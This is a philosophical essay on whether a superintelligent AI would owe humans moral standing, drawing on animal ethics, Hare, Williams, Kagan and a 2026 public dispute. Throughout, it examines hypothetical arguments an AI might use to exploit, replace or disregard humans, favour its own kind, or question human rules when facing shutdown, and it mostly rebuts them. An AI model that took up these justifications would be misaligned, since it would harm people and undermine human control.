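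This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10 in the example. But the true figure could be 1,000 as easily as 0, and a superintelligence might claim to have calculated it by methods humans could not check. The doubt also weakens human claims against other animals, because if people cannot compare well-being between different kinds of mind, they cannot say that a human's suffering is worse than a chimpanzee's.

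### The dispute of 2026

This problem became a public dispute in 2026. In their July essay, MacAskill and Caviola argued that enormous numbers of AI systems with moral standing would soon follow the first ones. Within a few years, according to the text in elDiarioAR, there could be so many that their collective interests would outweigh those of all humans.

Suleyman quoted this claim in a column in Mint and called it unacceptable to anyone concerned about humanity's future. His quotation omits words between "After a few years" and "their collective interests would outweigh", so what MacAskill and Caviola presented as a possibility reads like a firm prediction.

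They also did not conclude that humans should give way. They recommended measures that would help AI systems if they had moral standing and would have little downside if they didn't, such as letting a system leave a distressing conversation. They were willing to consider protections like those for children or pets, but thought it too risky for now to let AI systems own property or vote. The best argument for these measures is the history of surgery on newborns, where giving anaesthetic would have been a reasonable precaution even for a doctor who doubted that the babies could feel pain.

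Suleyman says that AI systems feel nothing and must stay that way. He thinks consciousness is very likely biological, and cites Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, which challenges the assumption that computation is enough to produce it. Suleyman accepts that the science is not settled, which fits badly with his flat statement that AIs are not conscious. But his case for not building conscious machines does not depend on that statement. If nobody creates super-beneficiaries, humans never have to weigh their own interests against theirs, and nobody is worse off for never having existed.

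He also argues that an AI that believed it had rights would be harder to control, because it would compete with humans for computing power and demand more autonomy. That may be true, but it does not affect whether the AI would have moral standing, since a human rival can be dangerous and still have it.

The AI that Suleyman proposes would feel nothing, so it would have no interests to outweigh human ones. But it would also lack the fellow feeling that Sutskever hopes for, a drawback Suleyman does not discuss. He relies on control instead. In Mint he describes Microsoft's draft code of conduct, under which an AI would be a subordinate whose only purpose is to serve humanity. If that control failed, a superintelligence that had never felt pain might see no reason to spare humans from it.

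In an August essay, Schneider agrees with Suleyman that there is no compelling evidence of consciousness in today's chatbots. She is more concerned about other systems, such as living human neurons grown on silicon chips and computers designed to work like brains. She also argues that either greater intelligence would give a conscious machine a higher moral status than humans have, or humans can no longer use intelligence to rank themselves above other animals. The threshold view avoids both conclusions only if its defenders can justify the threshold.

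In September Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attacked adding up well-being impartially. His essay, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), argues that many people at AI companies are utilitarians or close to it, and that their principles could lead them to accept replacing humans with happier AIs. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. That is one person's estimate, and other parts of the essay infer people's beliefs from their friends and spouses.

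Hendrycks's best argument is that people who shape an AI's values may have to choose between a safer future for humans and a chance of vastly more well-being for digital minds. Someone who simply adds up well-being could reasonably choose the gamble without wanting human extinction, and the public would never have agreed to it.

He also criticises a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. He objects that humans would be living in a terrarium, but 0.01% of the Sun's output is roughly two billion times as much power as humanity uses now. Humans would be far richer than they are today, and a utilitarian would lose very little by accepting the compromise. However, a strict utilitarian would still have a reason to take the last 0.01%, so humans would keep it only if the agreement held.

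Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, under which each individual should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This lets parents put their children first and humans put humanity first. But a superintelligence that followed the same rule might be more closely connected to its copies than to any human. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding which machines humans should build than for persuading a machine that already exists.

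The dispute continued into the autumn. On 1 November Suleyman published a post against building conscious superintelligence, and Sina's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026) reports that he called for anyone with evidence of consciousness in an AI to disclose it to the public at once. Later that month the philosopher Thomas Nagel dismissed the possibility of conscious chatbots, while Anthropic was introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of its models, according to Sandle (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*

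### Chimpanzees and acknowledged suffering

Researchers who infected chimpanzees with hepatitis could do so while believing that the animals were conscious. In 1985 the US Congress required laboratories to give primates surroundings that would promote their "psychological well-being", but it left the design of experiments to the researchers, who could withhold painkillers when they judged this scientifically necessary. Chimpanzees had some legal standing for decades while harmful experiments on them continued.

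People make the same distinction with other animals. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* observes that people generally agree that pigs can feel pain but still disagree strongly about how to treat them. Recognising animals' suffering has led to larger cages and pain relief, and it helped campaigners end most of the chimpanzee research, but much of the time it has only made using animals more expensive.

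Defenders of the argument from sentience can reply that people recognised the chimpanzees' suffering but gave it less weight than similar human suffering. If they had given it equal weight, they would have stopped many experiments sooner, though equal weight would not have ruled out every experiment. In a 2006 BBC documentary, the neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz told Singer that research on about 100 monkeys had helped some 40,000 people with Parkinson's disease. Singer replied that he could see such research as justifiable if there had been no other way to make the discovery.

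Singer would add that the researchers must be willing to use humans with similar mental capacities. A superintelligence could meet the corresponding condition if it experimented on 100 humans to cure 40,000 digital minds and was equally willing to use digital minds no more capable than those humans.

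## Consistency in how the stronger treat the weaker

A superintelligence that experimented on humans would at least be consistent if it were equally willing to experiment on digital minds no more capable than they are. Some people hope that consistency would also restrain it, while others fear that it would count against humans, given how they treat animals. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (October 2026), a campaign group's essay, combines two versions of this fear. It accuses humans of dreading the treatment they defend for animals, and it warns that AI is learning from that treatment. Either claim could be right without the other, because the accusation is about what humans may fairly complain of and the warning is about what causes an AI's behavior.

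People often confuse these arguments with two others. One is that a moral principle must apply to everyone, including whoever proposes it. The other is that a powerful being should treat weaker ones well in the hope that something stronger will treat it well.

### The charge of hypocrisy

The accusation against humans runs:

1. Humans use chimpanzees and defend this by saying that more intelligent beings may use less intelligent ones.
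2. Anyone who relies on a principle against others cannot consistently object when someone relies on it against them.
3. A superintelligence that used humans would be relying on the same principle.
4. So humans could not consistently object.

Rise for Animals directs the charge at AI experts such as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares has described a future in which AI, without hating humans, takes the resources they need and makes the world uninhabitable for them. But this is a prediction, not a moral complaint. People can fear being treated like animals without claiming that it would be wrong, just as a hunter who runs from a bear isn't accusing the bear of injustice.

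The charge applies to someone who makes that claim only if they also accept premise 1. Campaigners against animal experiments reject it, and babies have never defended any principle. The people in Caviola's studies who saved a human over a more capable chimpanzee don't seem to rely on premise 1 either, though they need some other principle and may face the same charge about it.

Humans who use chimpanzees may be hypocritical if they object to a superintelligent AI using them, but the AI could still wrong them. If one burglar robs another, the victim looks foolish when he complains, but the robbery is still a crime. Humans could also become consistent either by no longer objecting to being used or by no longer using chimpanzees.

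Someone might go further and claim that humans forfeited their protection by exploiting chimpanzees. This claim undermines the superintelligence's own defence, because humans could forfeit protection this way only if they wronged the chimpanzees. If they did, their greater intelligence did not entitle them to use chimpanzees, and a superintelligence's greater intelligence would not entitle it to use humans.

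The AI could still say that it was punishing the guilty, but it would then have to exempt babies, the staff of chimpanzee sanctuaries and many other people. Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town suggests in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* that a highly sentient AI would probably judge individuals separately from their species.

### What universalisability rules out

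*Universalisability* is the requirement to make the same moral judgement about all cases that are alike in the relevant respects. *Richard Hare*, an online profile of the British philosopher R. M. Hare, gives the example of a promise. If it is wrong for you to break a promise to me, it must be wrong for me to break the same promise to you when our roles are reversed. Immanuel Kant based his ethics on a similar idea, and the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, is an older related principle.

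Hare tried to derive substantial moral conclusions from this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes his example, in which A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a place where creditors may have their debtors imprisoned. If B says he ought to imprison A, he commits himself to a general principle about creditors and debtors, which implies that C ought to imprison B. B is unlikely to accept this. The argument works even if B owes nothing, because he must still accept the principle for the imaginary case in which he is in A's position.

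Applied to a superintelligence, it runs:

1. If a superintelligence judges that it ought to use humans, it is committed to a principle that applies to every similar case.
2. One such case is the imaginary one in which it is in the position of the humans.
3. It cannot sincerely accept being used in that case.
4. So it cannot sincerely judge that it ought to use humans.

Universalisability alone, without premise 3, rules out very little. It forbids principles that depend on who somebody is, such as "this machine may use others, but nobody may use it", but allows principles that depend on what somebody is like. Hare insisted that a universal principle can be very specific. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers fewer cases than "always tell the truth", but it is just as universal because it names nobody.

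On the invented scale where a human scores 100 and a superintelligence 10,000, the machine could therefore adopt the principle that any being above 1,000 may use any being below 1,000. This principle refers to no particular individual, and the machine gives up nothing by adopting it, since it will always score above 1,000. If it instead adopted the principle that any being may use those with at most a hundredth of its score, it would have to let a being that scored a million use it, but if it accepts that, its principle is perfectly universal.

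The same test applies to humans who say that persons may use non-persons. Their principle doesn't refer to particular individuals either, so they have to ask whether they could accept it if they were chimpanzees. A researcher would have to be willing to be infected with hepatitis if she were the animal in the cage. Most people who seriously imagine this would probably hesitate, and humans who want a superintelligence to take the test can hardly exempt themselves.

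Kant's version may protect humans even less. He argued that a man who resolved never to help anyone could not will that everybody do the same, because he would sometimes need help himself. The argument works only if the man is vulnerable. A superintelligence that needed nothing from anyone could perhaps will a world in which nobody helped anyone.

### Hare's fanatic

Premise 3 fails for anyone who would accept being used. *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates this with Captain Bligh, who thinks he ought to have a sailor named Burkitt flogged. Bligh must then accept that he should be flogged if he is ever in Burkitt's position. He can accept this only if he would rather see the disobedient flogged than escape a flogging himself.

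Hare (1963) called such a person a *fanatic*. His main example in *Toleration and Fanaticism* was a fascist who tramples on other people's interests for the sake of an ideal. A Nazi who sincerely wanted to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish would be making a universal judgement, however monstrous. At the time, Hare accepted that such a person could escape his argument.

Few humans are fanatics, because most people care a great deal about what happens to them. We can't assume that a machine would care in the same way. Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence wants only to make paperclips, and it values its own survival as a means to making more of them. It could consistently agree that if it were a human in the way, it should be turned into paperclips.

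Hare later tried to close the gap by arguing that someone who fully imagines being in another person's position must come to want what that person wants, just as strongly, for the case where they are in that position themselves. The Nazi's ideal then counts as one preference among many, with no extra weight for being an ideal. He cannot prescribe his victims' deaths unless his desire is stronger than all of theirs combined. Hare concluded that moral thinking, done properly, leads to *preference utilitarianism*, the view that people should satisfy preferences as far as possible, whoever has them.

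The blog post *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) objects that this confuses what I would want if I were in a situation with what I want now for that situation. If I imagine having racist preferences, I would then want people to act on them, but I don't now want anyone to do so. I would rather the imagined racist met a wider range of people and changed his mind. In the same way, the Nazi can admit that he would oppose the killing if he were Jewish and still insist that this opposition should not count.

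Hare knew the difference but thought that anyone who imagined the situation vividly enough would come to share the preference. The racist example makes this hard to believe. One reader replied that the Nazi hasn't really universalised his judgement, because he gives some people's interests less weight than others'. The post's author answered that this builds utilitarianism into the meaning of "universalise".

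The post also considers Singer's reply that if there are no moral facts, as Hare believed, the Nazi can't claim that his ideal is truer than anyone else's. But in that case, the Nazi doesn't need to claim this. A moral realist could say that the Nazi's principle is false, but then his mistake isn't inconsistency.

Part of Hare's argument may survive. In *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, Daskal (2019) finds an important problem in it but defends a more modest version. That version does not establish utilitarianism by itself, but it still places real constraints on moral judgements. A superintelligence could avoid those constraints by making no moral judgements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hare himself allowed for this. The machine could use humans without contradicting itself, as long as it never claimed that it ought to.

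Even if Hare's full argument worked, it might not save humans. A superintelligence that weighed all preferences by their strength would give human preferences their fair share, but that share could be about 1% in a world with enough digital minds.

### Hoping for the same from something stronger

Van Belle gives a superintelligence a self-interested reason to treat humans well. He coins the word "recurprocity" for the idea that a being can hope to be treated by its superiors roughly as it treats its own inferiors. If a superintelligence treats humans well, the more advanced AI that succeeds it may treat it well too. This reason doesn't depend on humans having anything to bargain or threaten with.

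Recurprocity is one of eight principles that Van Belle thinks such AIs might hold, each with a level of confidence.

| Principle | What it suggests | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recurprocity | Treat the weaker as you hope the stronger will treat you | High |
| Increasing morality | More sentient beings are more compassionate and just | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | More sentient beings draw finer moral distinctions | High |
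| Increasing diversity | Such beings differ more in their morals than humans do, for better and worse | High |
| Insurance | Preserve other species, because their qualities might be impossible to recover | High |
| Precaution | Protect beings that may be sentient | High |
| Bloodline | Favour offspring, parents and family | Low |
| Gradualism | Give less sentient species fewer rights and resources | High |

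Van Belle calls the list tentative, says no empirical evidence supports it, and describes the confidence levels as subjective. A "high" rating therefore reflects what he finds plausible and is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Some of the principles also have conflicting implications. Gradualism would let a superintelligence put its own needs before those of humans. With greater diversity, a few superintelligences might be crueller than any human, even if most were kind.

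We can state when recurprocity would be worth following. Let *B* be the value to the superintelligence of good treatment by a superior, and *C* the cost of treating humans well. Let *p* be the amount by which treating humans well raises its chance of good treatment. Then it gains, on average, if

*p* × *B* > *C*.

If *B* is 1,000 and *C* is 1, kindness is worthwhile only if *p* is more than 0.001. Even this low threshold may not be met, because *p* is the chance of meeting a superior multiplied by how much kindness would then raise the chance of good treatment. Suppose the superintelligence has a 5% chance of ever meeting a superior, and having been kind to humans would make good treatment 1 percentage point more likely. Then *p* is 0.0005, which is too low. If kindness made good treatment 10 percentage points more likely, *p* would be 0.005, five times the threshold.

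*p* could even be negative, since a superior might despise beings that wasted resources on weaker ones. If the superintelligence builds the superior itself, designing it carefully may work better than relying on setting it a good example.

### What would link one's conduct to a superior's

How a being treats the weaker could affect how the stronger treat it, most obviously because the stronger find out. Suppose every powerful being treated weaker beings as well as they had treated those weaker still. An exploiter would then expect to be exploited, and if everyone expected to meet something stronger, nobody would gain by breaking the rule. But a world in which everyone exploits the weaker is just as stable, because nobody in it gains by being kind. Even if the rule held, a superintelligence could exploit humans without breaking it, because humans exploited laboratory chimpanzees.

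Some decision theorists propose a link that doesn't depend on anyone finding out. If you play a game against an exact copy of yourself, your copy will presumably choose whatever you choose, so you have a reason to choose what you want it to choose. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies it to chains of beings in which the stronger can help the weaker but get nothing back.

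In his example, people stand in a long line, and each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person down. They don't know their places in the line, and they all reason similarly. Anyone who gives therefore has some reason to expect that the person above has given too. By the formula above, giving is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the person above gave by more than 40 percentage points, since 0.4 × $5 is $2.

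Many decision theorists would keep the $2, because giving it away doesn't make the person above give. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes the same disagreement about the Golden Rule. If only the effects of an action matter, following the rule can be irrational. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that best predicts a good outcome, so following the rule might be rational if those who treat others well tend to fare well, even if their kindness isn't the cause.

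Even people who accept evidential reasoning think one agent's choice is only limited evidence of what another will choose. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* explains that this evidence weakens as the two agents become less alike. A superintelligence might reason very differently from a far stronger agent, so it might learn little from its own choices about how that agent would treat it. Humans who freed their chimpanzees would learn even less about what a superintelligence would do, because they would have so little in common with it.

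In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares (So8res) calls it a common confusion to think that agents who reason this way would be friendly to one another. One of his examples is the suggestion that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

The chain must also have a top. In a second version of Oesterheld's example, people know their places in the line. The person at the top has nobody above her, so she keeps her $2. The second person therefore expects nothing from her and keeps his too, and so on down the line. People give in the original version partly because nobody knows who is first.

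A superintelligence would find it hard to be certain that nothing stronger existed. Older civilisations might exist elsewhere, or its makers might be testing it in a simulated world and watching how it treated the simulated humans. But the formula doesn't require certainty, and after a long enough search of the sky, *p* might fall below 0.001.

Many people have believed in a God far above them who sees and judges how they treat the weak. That belief has probably made some of them kinder, but it has been common in societies that hunted, caged and slaughtered animals in great numbers.

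Recurprocity also wouldn't give humans moral standing, since the superintelligence would be protecting them for its own sake. It would owe them treatment only as good as it hoped to receive itself, which might be comfortable captivity.

### Insurance and precaution

Van Belle's insurance principle applies even if there is no superior. A superintelligence might preserve humans because it could need something only they have. He suggests that an AI without a biological body might be unable to reproduce some human experiences, such as enjoying a meal or being heartbroken.

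The same kind of calculation applies, with *p* now the chance that humans turn out to be useful. NIH reasoned similarly when it kept some chimpanzees in reserve until hardly anyone was asking for them. It then paid for their retirement, but a superintelligence that lost interest in its humans might not do the same. Keeping humans as insurance also protects the species more than its members, because a few thousand people or a store of frozen embryos might be enough.

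The precautionary principle is closer to a moral argument. If a superintelligence wasn't sure that humans could suffer, it could make either of two mistakes. It might protect humans who felt nothing, which would waste some resources, or it might torment humans who felt a great deal. If the second mistake is much worse, the superintelligence should protect humans even when it thinks they probably feel nothing.

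This would help humans against a sceptical machine that attributed their talk of pain to evolution, provided that the machine thought suffering was bad. But the protection might be weak. Van Belle gives the example of Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022, which covers lobsters and octopuses. Under the Act, a committee may report on whether the government has properly considered how its policies affect the welfare of such animals, and ministers must respond, but the Act does not ban boiling lobsters.

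### What an AI might learn from the treatment of animals

The warning in the Rise for Animals essay is about cause and effect:

1. AI systems learn from what humans write and do.
2. This record is full of humans exploiting animals and justifying it by their superior intelligence.
3. An AI that learned this justification could apply it to humans.
4. So by exploiting animals, humans make it more likely that AI will exploit them.

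The essay quotes Sam Tucker of the animal advocacy group Open Paws, who asks people to imagine training an AI to think that greater intelligence lets it do what it wants with others. It also cites a documentary's claim that AI already feeds and slaughters animals on some farms. Rise for Animals concludes that the worst outcome might be humans being farmed rather than going extinct, and that people should start practising the care they want AI to learn.

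Premises 1 and 2 are broadly true, though the record also includes Bentham, Singer and the campaign to retire research chimpanzees. Premise 3 needs more support, because learning about a practice is different from accepting its justification. A historian may know how slave owners ran their plantations and be able to reproduce their arguments convincingly, and may oppose slavery more strongly as a result. An AI could likewise describe factory farming, predict how a farmer would defend it and even run the farm, without adopting the principle that the more intelligent may use the less intelligent. Running farms would give it skills it could use against humans, but not a motive to do so.

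It is also unclear which principle an AI would take from the record. The animals humans use are less intelligent than humans, but they are also weaker, belong to other species and can't complain in words. If Caviola's participants are typical, people's choices fit "humans first" better than "the most intelligent first". An AI that copied "humans first" exactly would protect humans, but one that translated it into "my own kind first" would not.

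Deliberate teaching could go wrong too. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* observes that current training techniques compress and distort the lessons people try to teach AI. If developers tried to teach a model to be kind to animals, it might learn something narrower or stranger. The essay's argument about the content of the training data can't show what models have actually learned, but testing them can.

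An AI might also learn how humans behave and hold it against them. Mindplex, an online magazine, imagines a superintelligent robot called Asimov that finds the human moral code full of exceptions, since humans respect conscious life except for the animals they eat and avoid violence except in just wars. Asimov then realises that people are about to switch it off, which their rules allow, and Mindplex asks whether it would start to question those rules. A robot that did might treat animals better, or it might decide that human morality had no authority over it.

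Van Belle contrasts two ideas about how an AI gets its values. In the first, it absorbs human values through training. In the second, it then revises those values itself and may end up far from where it started. The record of how humans treat animals would matter most under the first idea. Under the second, it would affect only the AI's starting values, unless the AI later used the record as evidence in judging humans.

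If AI absorbs its values from training, animals may gain little from the argument. Van Belle recommends training AI mostly on morally good material, with only as much of the dark side of human life as it needs to avoid being naive. A company that followed this advice could remove defences of factory farming from its data while every farm stayed open. Closing the farms would be slower and much more expensive, and centuries of writing about them would remain. But closing them would add a still rare example to the record of a powerful species giving up a large benefit for the sake of weaker ones.

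## Species membership, kinship and having created the AI

Many people would save a human ahead of a more capable chimpanzee, so they seem to think that being human counts for something in itself. If they are right, humans don't have to be especially clever or rational to have a claim on one another. But a superintelligence isn't human, and it may not see why being human should matter. Humans could also appeal to their relationship with it, for example by pointing out that they made it or that it learned from them.

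A relationship can give someone a moral reason to treat another being well, or it can merely cause them to do so. A dog guards a burglar's house because it is attached to the burglar, whether or not he deserves protection. A just claim on a superintelligence requires a moral reason, though a cause such as attachment might be enough to keep humans alive.

### Williams and the benevolent visitors

The best-known defence of putting humans first is Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. Williams argues that humans are important to humans, which he finds neither surprising nor shameful. People send help to human beings in a burning building without first asking how self-aware they are. He doesn't claim that humans are important from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks it has none.

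Singer and others use *speciesism* to mean giving a being more or less weight merely because of its species, and they compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves seldom stopped at "he's black" and instead falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. By contrast, "it's a human being" usually works as a reason on its own. Williams admits that this doesn't rule out prejudice. A critic could say that the prejudice is so deep that people can't think of even bad reasons for it.

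He also asks why self-awareness should count when being human does not. If it counts because humans value it, then being human should count too, since humans also value that. If it counts because a world with self-aware beings is simply better, the argument appeals again to the universe's point of view. Julian Savulescu, whose reply Grau (2016) discusses in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that people have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whether or not anyone disapproves of it. This is a good answer for pain, which is bad for whoever feels it, but it is harder to give for self-awareness.

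Williams ends by imagining visitors from space. If they wanted to eat people, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and humans should defend themselves. He finds the case harder if the visitors are benevolent, have much more experience than humans of running peaceful societies, and offer to painlessly remove human prejudices and some of the cultural differences that cause trouble. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. The resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques.

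Williams then supposes that these fair-minded visitors study human history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. They couldn't rule out that any reluctance they felt was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

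*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, argues that morally advanced aliens would not experiment on humans, because even humans have thought of a "prime directive" against interfering with less developed civilisations. It therefore asks Williams's question only about malevolent aliens, the case he considered easy. Its optimism about moral aliens is also doubtful, because American laboratories were already using chimpanzees in the 1960s, when *Star Trek* made the prime directive famous.

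Williams's harder case resembles what many AI developers hope to build, a system wiser and kinder than people. If they succeeded, humans might have to decide whether to follow its advice.

### Singer's answer

In a passage that Grau quotes, Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a well-informed and fair-minded judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if there were none, he said, people should reject the instinct to stand by their species, as they should the instinct to stand by their tribe.

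Savulescu also accepted that humans might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. He held that people may resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone who rejects loyalty to the species could morally justify resisting.

Someone who believes in individual rights can hold that nobody may kill innocent persons to improve the universe. This principle isn't specific to humans, and it would protect the visitors from humans too. Williams's challenge is therefore most serious for people who add up well-being and have no independent objection to killing. But those who rely on rights must still defend a threshold for having rights that includes humans.

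Singer's answer also depends on the visitors being right. People could agree with him that they should do what is right and still distrust the visitors' judgment, as they might distrust the judgment of Agar's post-persons. A superintelligence that recommended humanity's disappearance would have a conflict of interest, because it would stand to gain control of the planet.

### If the machine has a side too

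Williams says that, as things are, no member of another species can be moved by reasons that appeal to its own species. Chimpanzees can't organise under a banner. A superintelligence could, and it might then reason as follows:

1. Members of a group may give extra weight to their own group because it is theirs.
2. Humans rely on this when they put humans first.
3. Superintelligent AIs could form a group of the same kind.
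4. So those AIs may put AIs first.

Humans who accept the first two steps would find it hard to reject the conclusion. They could say that only humans' loyalty to other humans is legitimate, but that would give humans the absolute importance Williams denied they have. Williams could accept the conclusion, since in his view each side would have its own loyalty and there would be no higher authority to decide between them. Human loyalty would give humans a reason to defend themselves, but it would not give the machine a reason to spare them.

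Loyalty has limits. A father may pull his daughter out of a fire before he helps a stranger's child, but he may not take the other child's kidney because his daughter needs one. With similar limits, a superintelligence could give its own kind the last place in a lifeboat but couldn't experiment on humans. However, the father's limits come from the other child's moral standing, so humans would need some ground other than loyalty for their own standing before they could appeal to such limits. Humans would also have to observe the same limits towards chimpanzees.

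Williams thought that concern for animals was part of being humane, and he never meant to excuse cruelty to them. He also thought that critics of speciesism quite often had a point about particular policies. Grau, who finds the case for vegetarianism compelling, defends only the claim that being human can matter morally. He doesn't say how much it matters, and he allows that an animal could sometimes have a status equal to or higher than a human's.

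It is also unclear who would count as one of "us". Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon. He thinks people wouldn't mind much, and infers that species doesn't matter to them. Grau replies that the silicon people would count as human, because the everyday idea of humanity is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) describe artificial people who live in society without knowing they are artificial, and say demoting them when somebody found out would be a cruel mistake.

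If the idea of humanity is that broad, it could perhaps include an AI, and humans and the AI might then be loyal to each other because of their shared humanity. But the silicon neighbours in these examples think and live as other people do. A superintelligence that ran as ten thousand copies, and had never been a child or expected to die, would be much harder to think of as a fellow human.

### What an individual could have been

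In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) defends a view that might explain why people put humans first without making species itself important. He had long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but came to doubt it. In a lecture described on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he used the example of Superman. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he comes from another planet and belongs to another species.

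Kagan thinks most people accept what he calls *modal personism*, on which a being counts for more if it is a person or could have been one. ("Modal" means concerning possibility.) By a person he means someone who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. Someone who suffered severe brain damage soon after birth may never become a person in this sense but could have been one without the injury, whereas a dog with the same mental capacities could not. Kagan therefore thinks the human's interests may count for more than the dog's, though he isn't confident that the view can be adequately defended.

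In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) says that Kagan misconstrues his argument. He agrees that Kagan's view isn't speciesist, but points out that defenders of natural law ethics already hold the similar view that someone counts for more if typical adults of their species are persons. DeGrazia, quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, objects that although we may reasonably regret that an accident prevented someone from becoming a person, this doesn't clearly give them a higher status.

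McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, asks why Kagan's category of modal persons leaves out those who can still become persons. A healthy newborn's chance of becoming a person seems to matter at least as much as an injured adult's lost chance to become one. But if Kagan includes potential persons, a foetus late in pregnancy might have a higher moral status than that adult, which most people would find hard to accept.

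Including potential persons could also raise the status of animals. McMahan imagines inserting genes that make a dog's brain grow new tissue, so that the dog gets a little cleverer every month and becomes a person after several years. It would still be the same dog. If that were possible, dogs and chimpanzees could be modal persons too, and being human would no longer confer special status.

Unlike Williams's view, Kagan's wouldn't let a superintelligence favour other machines merely because they were machines, which is an advantage for humans. It would also protect humans who are not persons, as long as persons had the highest status. If post-persons ranked higher, humans would have to argue that they could have been post-persons themselves. A slow enhancement like the dog's might make that true of every human, but it might also make it true of every chimpanzee.

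### Dignity as a gift

Many religious people think human dignity doesn't depend on any ability, because God gave it. In Genesis, God creates humans in his own image and gives them dominion over the animals. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 document on AI, holds that a person's worth rests on being created in God's image, not on skills or cognitive achievements. This belief doesn't require a flattering view of humans. Williams gives the example of Luther, who thought humans were hideously fallen and could not save themselves, but that their fate was still a central concern to God.

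If this view is true, it gives humans the ranking they usually want. Newborn babies and people with dementia have the same dignity as everyone else, chimpanzees rank below them, and no machine can reduce human dignity by being more intelligent. The view would also justify humans' moral standing as well as encourage good treatment of them, because if God gave humans this worth, every moral agent has a reason to respect it, including an AI that humans built.

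To grant humans moral standing because of a God-given dignity, a superintelligence would have to accept that God exists and gave humans this dignity. It could not infer either claim from human abilities, and intelligent people have disagreed about God for thousands of years. A believer, like a moral realist, can reply that the machine would be mistaken if it refused. But if it asked for evidence, it would get the same arguments that have failed to persuade many humans.

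A superintelligence might also ask about its own status. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that a god who gave humans a higher status than AIs with the same minds and social relationships would be morally deficient. They add that a god who cares enough to give humans souls might give the right sort of machine a soul too. Believers can accept that machines may also have dignity. They would struggle more to answer a superintelligence that claimed God had given it a higher dignity than humans, since they could not refute this by comparing abilities.

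The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights affirms the inherent dignity of all humans without mentioning God or explaining where that dignity comes from, so people with very different beliefs could support it. Omitting the explanation works when everyone already accepts that humans have dignity, but a superintelligence might ask for one.

### Whether makers have a claim on what they make

Humans will have made the first superintelligence, or made the systems that made it. Some people might think it therefore owes humans something, perhaps even obedience. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss an extreme version of this thought, which they call the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot with a humanlike mind that can feel joy and suffering. It costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription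 instead. When the robot protests, the owner replies that it should be grateful for the time it has had.

They compare the owner to Ana and Vijay, a couple who have a son and give him eight happy years. On his ninth birthday, the couple decide they would rather buy a boat. They can't easily find anyone to take him, so they kill him painlessly. Ana and Vijay point out that they would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen. Although the boy owes his existence to his parents, they clearly have no right to kill him.

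Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that the duties fall mostly on the AI's creators. People who deliberately create a being that can suffer become responsible for how its life goes, as parents do. They may be more responsible than parents, because they might be able to choose how happy the being normally is. Someone who ran a simulated world full of conscious beings could alter those beings' minds, send them disasters or bring them back from the dead, and so would have something like the duties of a god.

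Humans also have a selfish reason to reject existential debt. A superintelligence might one day breed humans, give them pleasant lives and kill them when it needed the space. It could tell them that they had nothing to resent because they owed it their existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention a similar defence of killing a steer that has lived happily on a ranch and exists only because the rancher planned to sell its meat. They aren't sure how well that defence works for cattle, but they reject it for beings with humanlike minds.

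A milder claim is that a superintelligence would owe its makers some gratitude. Jane English argued in 1979 that grown children don't owe their parents anything in return for past sacrifices, and that what they should do for their parents depends on friendship. Others think children do owe gratitude, but usually for years of care given for the child's own sake. Companies, by contrast, build AI mainly to sell or use it. And if a system has no interests, existing isn't good for it, so humans haven't given it anything to be grateful for.

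Most humans have had no part in building AI. If making a superintelligence gave people a claim on it, the claim would belong mainly to some engineers, and perhaps to the millions of people whose writing it learned from. A herder who never wrote anything online would have no claim, and neither would a baby born afterwards. Having created the AI could therefore at most give some humans an extra claim on it, as parents have on their children, but it couldn't be the reason humans matter for their own sake.

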